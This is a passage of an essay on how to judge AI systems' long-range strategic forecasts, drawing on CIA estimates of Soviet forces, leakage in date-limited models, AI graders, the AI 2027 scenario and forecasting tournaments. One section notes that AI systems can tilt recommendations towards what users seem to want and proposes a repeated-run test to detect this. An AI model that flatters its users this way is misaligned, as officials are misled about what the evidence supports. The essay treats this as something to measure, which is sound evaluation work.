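- the missiles the Soviet Union was testing in 1975, with the dates of the tests
- how long earlier types had taken to go from first test to full deployment
- the limits in the arms control agreements of 1972 and the positions in the talks that followed
- the CIA's reports on the Soviet economy
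- the agencies' projections from the previous ten years, beside the forces that the Soviet Union had actually built

The last item is the comparison that the CIA's reviewers did not recommend until 1989, so including it would give the system an advantage over the analysts. A fair test would run the system once with the comparison and once without it.

The file would also lack much of what the analysts had, including satellite photographs, intercepted signals from missile tests and any reports from agents. Much of this is still secret. The researcher could use the descriptions of Soviet forces in the declassified estimates instead, but those descriptions also reflect the analysts' view of which evidence mattered. If the system did worse than the agencies, the missing evidence might explain it.

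Choosing the baseline takes as much care as assembling the file. A rule of "half the force every ten years" would have been very accurate, but choosing it now relies on hindsight. A more natural rule in 1975 was that the previous decade would repeat. The Soviet Union had 209 intercontinental missile launchers in 1965 and 1,527 in April 1972, so it had built at least 86% of the later force in seven years. Applying that rule would have led to nearly the same mistake the agencies made. The fairest test would use one rule, such as "the last ten years will repeat", for every question, chosen before anyone looks at the outcomes.

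To score the answer, the researcher could ask for the probabilities that the new share would exceed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and average their Brier scores. This gives a forecaster who narrowly misses a better score than one who is far off. The percentages below are invented because the agencies gave none.

| Forecaster | Over 20% | Over 40% | Over 60% | Over 80% | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
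| The agencies, on one reading of "over 90%" | 100% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 0.43 |
| "The last ten years will repeat" | 100% | 100% | 90% | 75% | 0.34 |
| Someone who treats every share as equally likely | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0.10 |
| The AI system | 95% | 80% | 45% | 15% | 0.07 |

The AI system scores far better than the agencies here, but so does the forecaster who knows nothing about the Soviet Union, because the true figure happened to fall near the middle of the range. If the Soviet Union had replaced 95% of its force, the agencies would have scored almost perfectly, and the system would have scored 0.27, only slightly better than the uninformed forecaster's 0.30.

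A good answer to this one question would show fairly little. If the researcher had ruled out leakage, it would suggest that a careful reader of the 1975 evidence could have given a lower figure, and the system's reasons might show which evidence pointed that way. It could not show that the system is good at long-range forecasting, because the system may have been lucky or may predict delays for every programme. A system that always predicted delays would have done well on Soviet force modernization in the 1970s and badly on the missile buildup of the 1960s. To test the system's forecasting ability, the researcher would need many questions that do not depend on the same assumption, including plenty that the agencies answered correctly.

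Leakage would remain the hardest thing to rule out. Even if the system had never seen the 56% figure, a few stray documents about Soviet stagnation in the 1980s could be enough to lower its answer. As one check, the researcher could give the same system a second file in which Soviet factories replace missiles twice as fast. If its answer hardly changes, it is probably not relying on the file.

The researcher could also give the original file to a modern model and compare the scores, but the modern model might score higher because of greater ability as well as leakage. Zhang and Stadie warn that comparing it with a model that is too weak can make leakage look larger than it is.

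Even a result free of leakage would apply only to the date-limited model. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound, because it excludes anything leakage might have added. That description is reasonable for share prices, where the date-limited and ordinary models are fairly similar. It is less useful to an official deciding whether to trust a much more powerful system with different training.

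### Predicting what closed archives contain

Historians have proposed a different test that a current system could take. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in retrodiction, which means predicting what unseen evidence about the past will show. Organisers would collect newly released documents, describe their background to experts, and ask the experts to predict what the documents say. The group includes Marc Trachtenberg, the historian of the CIA's economic estimates, and Philip Tetlock. Gill and colleagues argue that committing to a prediction before seeing the evidence also guards against hindsight bias.

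An AI system could enter the same tournament. The Soviet estimates still have thousands of deleted passages, and a system could predict the contents of some before the CIA releases them. The exact passages could not be in its training data unless someone had leaked them, although memoirs or other documents might contain some of the same information. This would test how well the system infers hidden facts from partial evidence, which is much of an analyst's work. It would not test foresight, because the system could use everything that historians have learned since. The organisers also could not control when, or whether, the CIA releases the passages.

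### AI systems as graders of old estimates

AI systems could also help with the review itself. Abbot Smith thought that the estimates written by 1969 contained at least 25,000 judgments, too many for a few historians to sort and check. An AI system could read the declassified pages, pull out each claim, label it as a fact, a projection or an explanation, and compare the projections with later evidence. For this work, a modern model's knowledge of what happened is useful, but it may distort how the model reads the forecasts.

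There seem to be no published figures for how well AI graders agree with human ones on declassified estimates. The closest figures come from the leakage studies. El Lahib and colleagues had an AI model rate the amount of leakage in each web page and compared its ratings with human ones for 134 documents. The ratings were identical for 76.1% of the documents. Most of the disagreements were small, so the weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was high at 0.85. A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

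Li and colleagues checked an AI grader against people on 36 samples of written reasoning. The grader agreed with them 94% of the time both on whether the logic was consistent and on whether the model had kept to its cutoff date. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64 for logic and 0.86 for the cutoff. It was lower for logic because nearly all the samples were consistent, and two graders who both said "consistent" almost every time would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Chance would inflate agreement in the same way in a review of intelligence estimates if, as Smith believed, most of the judgments were easy and correct.

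These figures may also overstate the AI graders' accuracy. El Lahib and colleagues refined their instructions to the grader by testing them on the same 134 documents, so it might agree less well with people on new documents. Deciding whether a web page mentions an event from after 2021 is also easier than deciding whether "serious strains" came true. At 76% agreement, a grader would differ from human graders on about 6,000 of Smith's 25,000 judgments. If the errors were random, many would cancel out in an average score, but hindsight would push many of them in the same direction.

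An AI grader that has read thousands of accounts of the Soviet collapse might judge the 1985 estimate on Soviet domestic troubles with hindsight. It might count the estimate's phrase about a threat "at some unforeseeable future time" as a warning, or judge its confidence in the Kremlin's control more harshly than a reader in 1985 would have. AI graders can also favour events they already know when choosing what to grade. Luo and colleagues used one modern model both to select historical events and to mark the answers about them, and they acknowledge that this biased their results towards events the model knew.

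Reviewers can reduce the risk of hindsight bias by having one grader interpret the forecasts and another judge the outcomes, as Lehner and his colleagues did with people. But withholding the outcome of a famous event from a modern AI model achieves little, because the model probably learned it in training. Reviewers could therefore have people read a random sample of forecasts and compare the probabilities they assign with the AI grader's. If the AI grader assigns higher probabilities than the human readers for famous events that happened, but not for obscure ones, hindsight is the likely reason. The human readers also know about events such as the Soviet collapse, so this comparison would show only whether hindsight affects the AI grader more than it affects them.

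Mistakes in extraction are easier to catch. Reviewers can require an exact quotation and page number for every claim, which lets anyone check the claims the system found. Someone still has to read some of the pages in full to find claims it missed.

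## What could a long record show about strategic advice from an AI system?

If an AI system writes an assessment today of the world in 2041, nobody will know how well it did until long after its owners have replaced it. In the meantime, reviewers can score its shorter forecasts, rerun a stored copy and look for early effects of its advice. Within a year or two, this record could show whether the system forecasts well months ahead. It would be much weaker evidence about whether a government should follow the system's advice on a fifteen-year strategy.

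### What an outcome can check

An AI strategic assessment can contain forecasts, causal claims and recommendations. Suppose a government is deciding whether to tighten its limits on selling advanced chips to a rival. An AI system forecasts that the rival will have its own advanced chip factory by 2035. It also claims that tighter limits would lead the rival to have the factory three years sooner, and recommends keeping the current limits.

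At the end of 2035, anyone can check whether the factory exists. The causal claim is harder to check because it compares two futures, only one of which will happen. If the government tightens the limits and the factory opens in 2032, the rival might have opened it that year anyway. The recommendation depends on the causal claim and on how much the government values slowing the rival compared with its own companies' sales, and no outcome can show whether that preference was right.

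Published proposals to use AI in intelligence work contain examples of each kind of statement. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), CIA deputy director Michael Ellis forecast in April 2026 that all the agency's analytic platforms would include "AI co-workers" within two years. A reviewer can check this in 2028 if the CIA discloses enough and people agree on what counts as a co-worker. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier makes the causal claim that the American intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete unless they change. If they change and stay useful, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. He also recommends a series of investments and policy changes. Reviewers could later find out whether the agencies improved after making them, but not whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

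Forecasters can make causal claims somewhat easier to check by giving probabilities for what would follow each possible action. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked similar questions with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, how fast AI progress would speed up and how society would change in several hypothetical situations.

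In the chip example, the AI system might give the factory a 60% chance of opening by 2032 if the government tightens the limits and a 40% chance if it does not. The 20-point gap is the causal claim. If the government tightens the limits and the factory opens on time, the 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the 40% forecast gets no score. A system that gave 60% in both cases would get the same score, even though its forecasts implied that the limits made no difference.

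Researchers could test such gaps if the government chose between actions at random. A government could do this for small decisions, such as which of 200 exporters to inspect this year, but no government will set its chip policy that way.

### How far agencies have gone

In the spring of 2026 the CIA disclosed that it had used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement. It does not appear to have published the report or any measure of its accuracy. The agency had tested 300 AI projects in the previous year, including some for data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. It also plans to give analysts AI assistants that will help them draft assessments, check findings and spot trends. Ellis said that people would still make the important decisions.

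*How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency are also changing how they work so that they can adopt AI quickly. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that his agency cannot wait for "a risk-free approach" and has to move fast. According to the headline on his remarks, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Correcting mistakes along the way is sensible for translation, where a speaker of the language can find a mistake the same day. Nobody can correct a fifteen-year judgment that way, because for most of the period there will be no clear sign that it is wrong.

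These accounts describe help with analysis, and none reports that an agency adopted a strategy because an AI system recommended it. But helping with analysis is close to giving strategic advice. In *ai and expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation, in which officials who cannot observe a foreign government themselves rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret it for them. An analyst who asks an AI system for a first draft delegates part of that work again. If the system gives a coup a 70% chance and the analyst changes this to "possible", a later reviewer who has only the final text cannot tell what the system estimated.

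### The system will be gone before the verdict

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of more than 50 tests into an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 110 times before a fifteen-year forecast could be judged.

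This comparison exaggerates the problem a little. Epoch AI counts any rise in the index as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. An agency also doesn't need to switch systems every seven weeks. If it replaced its system every two years, it would be using its eighth by the time of the verdict. Officials would then know how well the first system had forecast, and would have to decide what that implied about the eighth.

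Reviewers of the Soviet estimates faced a milder version of this difficulty. The people who wrote the estimates changed, but some of their assumptions lasted. For example, a careful 1980 review of the overestimates of force modernization could have helped analysts who had not worked on the earliest ones. An old AI system's record would be useful in the same way if its successors made the same mistakes.

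A new model may repeat some of an older model's errors, because a company usually trains both on much of the same text and may not build the new one from scratch. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) suggests that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably all built on one base model, although this is an outsiders' guess that OpenAI has not confirmed. Models that learned from the same history books might, for example, both tend to expect governments to survive, even if the newer one reasons much better.

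There seems to be no published study that follows a forecasting bias through several versions of one AI system. The available evidence is indirect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models played a complex board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience. A system in use may therefore repeat a mistake until its developers retrain it, but the test did not examine whether the mistake would survive retraining.

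Researchers could test whether a new system has the same bias as an old one by correcting the new system's forecasts using the old system's record. Suppose that events the old system called 80% likely happened only 65% of the time. The researchers would change each of the new system's 80% forecasts to 65%. If the new system has the same bias, its average Brier score on those forecasts will improve by about 0.02. If its 80% forecasts were already accurate, the correction will make the score worse by the same amount.

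The two systems should answer different questions in this test. If both forecast the same 50 elections and unusually many incumbent governments lose, both may look biased towards incumbents because of the same chance results.

### What a stored model makes possible

If reviewers have kept an AI system's model, instructions and evidence, they can remove one report from the evidence and have the system write its estimate again, which they cannot do with the analysts of 1975.

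They can also ask it the same question hundreds of times, requesting a probability each time. This would show how much a single answer depends on chance, but averaging the answers would not remove a bias. Suppose the evidence justifies a forecast of 55%, but the system's answers center on 40% and typically fall about ten points above or below it. The average of 100 answers will probably be within two points of 40%, which is still about 15 points too low. An official who saw only how closely two such averages agreed could easily trust them too much.

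Repeated runs are perhaps most useful for testing recommendations, because AI systems can lean towards what their users seem to want. A reviewer could give a system the chip question with a note that the minister favours tighter limits, then give it the same evidence with a note that the minister opposes them. If the system recommends tighter limits in 80 of 100 runs with the first note and 30 of 100 with the second, its advice depends heavily on the minister's opinion. Reviewers can find this out in an afternoon, without waiting for any outcome. The test would not have worked on the Board of National Estimates, because its members would have remembered the first question.

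A passing result would show only that the system was consistent. It could recommend the same bad policy 200 times.

Stored models will also become more useful with time. In 2041, a capable model whose training ended in 2026 will be the kind of date-limited language model that researchers now lack for 1975. Reviewers could ask it about matters whose importance nobody saw in 2026, as with the split between Moscow and Beijing in Abbot Smith's example. They would still have to avoid questions that hint at the answers.

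All this requires someone to preserve the model. If an agency uses a model that runs on a company's computers and the company withdraws it, the agency may have thousands of pages of the model's answers but no way to ask it further questions.

### Interim reviews

Reviewers have already checked long-range forecasts of AI progress before their end dates. Humans made these forecasts, so the results do not show how well AI systems forecast, but they do show how much a reviewer can learn in the first few years.

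In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over programming during 2027 and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. In early 2026 the authors graded its predictions for 2025 against what happened. The following table gives four of the comparisons, in which "the leading company" is OpenAI.

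| Subject | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date by which the leading company was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | At most about 2 months among the top American companies |

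For each of 15 numerical predictions, the AI Futures Project estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. If the scenario expects a change to take six months and it takes nine, the pace is 67%. The project put the overall pace at about 65%. Seven of the predictions were about computing power, so the project first averaged the results within each subject to keep computing power from dominating. A plain average of all the predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%.

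The choice of average affects the forecast. The scenario was published about 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the expected pace, those 21 months become about 32, and at 84% they become 25. The authors made a similar calculation, but they expected growth in computing power to slow, so they moved their dates later. Later in 2026 they dropped some of the old predictions, regraded the rest, and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%.

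Two of the original grades depended on what the reviewers took as the prediction. The first was for the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI could complete 80% of the time. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the published graph, but that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace in the model it was meant to show. The second was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. One of the scenario's writers explained that they had overestimated this speed-up for early 2025 because they wrote before METR published a trial in which programmers took longer when they used AI tools. Lowering that starting estimate also lowered the grade.

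The authors judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. They were grading their own predictions, and they acknowledged that a long passage on how companies train their models was easy to get right because it was already true when they wrote it. Still, they gave critics far more to check than the scenarios in *Global Trends* did. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail is valuable even if the particular story is unlikely.

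None of the grades settled the scenario's main claim, that automated research would lead to vastly more capable AI within about a year. The authors thought that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with high confidence whether this process would begin in 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute has found errors in the opposite direction. In late 2025 it asked a panel how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

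The forecast for 2026 was certainly too low, but as a reader of the report pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about once in 20 tries. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the experts underestimated the systems' ability, but weak evidence of how much.

An older tournament provides more outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity and related developments, and 38 of these now have answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems later achieved on four tests, while domain experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to one of those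 results, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The same people had overestimated green technology. Domain experts predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters have not always underestimated AI, either. In a separate survey for 2025, their combined forecasts were about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

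The other 134 questions in the 2022 tournament remain open, including all those about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The next group will have answers in 2030.

### Can good forecasts earn trust in strategic advice?

People who favour using forecasting records argue that any strategy depends on beliefs about what will happen. A system that has been well calibrated on thousands of questions about dozens of countries has shown that many of its beliefs are accurate, and an AI system can build such a record much faster than a committee can. Officials already take advice from people with no scored record. On this view, officials should compare the AI system with those advisers, and need not wait to see whether it is right about 2041 before considering its advice.

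Short-range records of this kind already exist. In early 2026 Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 AI forecasting programs answered 297 questions about events that took place within months. Professional forecasters still beat the programs. An agency could use such results to choose between systems, or to decide that its own analysts were better.

Sceptics reply that strategic work lacks the feedback that makes these records informative, because the most common forecasting questions are those that resolve soon. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes this complaint about a leading test of AI forecasting, noting that few of the test's questions have resolved and that those are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the limits of AI, but which questions have resolved does not depend on who makes the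 complaint.

Strategic recommendations are also rare. If a good adviser's recommendations work out 70% of the time and a useless adviser's 50% of the time, a standard statistical test would need about 37 separate recommendations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the good adviser from the useless one. A government that received three such recommendations a year would need about 12 years, even if it learned at once how each had turned out.

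The 2022 tournament gives the sceptics some evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose views of the distant future were more credible, but accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about long-term risks. Officials who picked the most accurate forecasters would still have heard a range of views about the year 2100. This doesn't prove that short-range skill is no help in long-range forecasting, since nobody knows yet whose long-range views are right. The scores also rested on only 38 resolved questions, so they measured each person's skill imprecisely, which would hide a modest correlation.

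Forecasters can agree on every short-range question and still disagree about what the answers imply. Epoch AI observes that someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late because they expect slow progress on tests, or because they think the tests are a poor guide to human-level AI. Two forecasters who differ only on the second point will predict the same test scores, so no scores will show which of them is right.

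A forecasting record therefore seems most useful for ruling systems out. If a system is badly calibrated over two years, officials have little reason to trust its account of the next fifteen. If it does well, they have reason to use it for similar short-range questions and to test its causal claims in stages.

In the chip example, the system could state that if tighter limits push the rival to build its own factory, the rival's spending on chip-making machines should rise by at least half within two years. If the government tightens the limits and spending stays flat, officials will have reason to doubt the claim years before 2032. But a government that judges every policy after two years will abandon the ones that take ten to work, so the system should say in advance how soon each effect ought to appear.

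### What to record now

A reviewer in 2041 will be able to use only what people keep from the start. For each AI strategic assessment, the agency that commissions it should keep:

- a copy of the model and its settings, or a contract that obliges the company to preserve them
- the exact question and instructions, the documents the system received, and every web page it read, as the page stood that day
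- all the system's answers, including those that nobody used, and a separate copy of the text as the analysts edited it
- a probability, a deadline and a marking rule for each forecast, with separate forecasts for each action the government was considering
- forecasts on the same questions from a simple rule, such as "no change", and from human analysts who have not seen the system's answers
- the recommendation, the options the system rejected, the values it assumed, and the early signs that would count against it
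- what officials decided and why, even if they ignored the advice.

When the agency changes systems, it should put the same open questions to the old and new systems on the same day, so that any difference between their answers comes from the systems and not from the news. It should also show each new assessment beside those of the previous ten years, whichever system wrote them, as the CIA's reviewers recommended in 1989 for missile projections.

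These files should keep every old forecast when a newer one is added. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that its panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact within nine months, and a file with only the latest figures would not show that change. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, never edits its predictions after publication and prints a reason for every verdict. It graded ten of its predictions from 2025 and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is 20% if the partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits, so the marking rule should also state in advance what earns partial credit.

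Secret assessments need an extra safeguard, because outsiders cannot see whether anyone has altered them. The agency could publish a digital fingerprint of each assessment, a short code calculated from the file's contents, on the day it finishes the file. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but it no longer matches the file if someone changes a single word. To prevent leakage, the agency should also keep the forecasts and their verdicts out of the text that developers use to train later systems.
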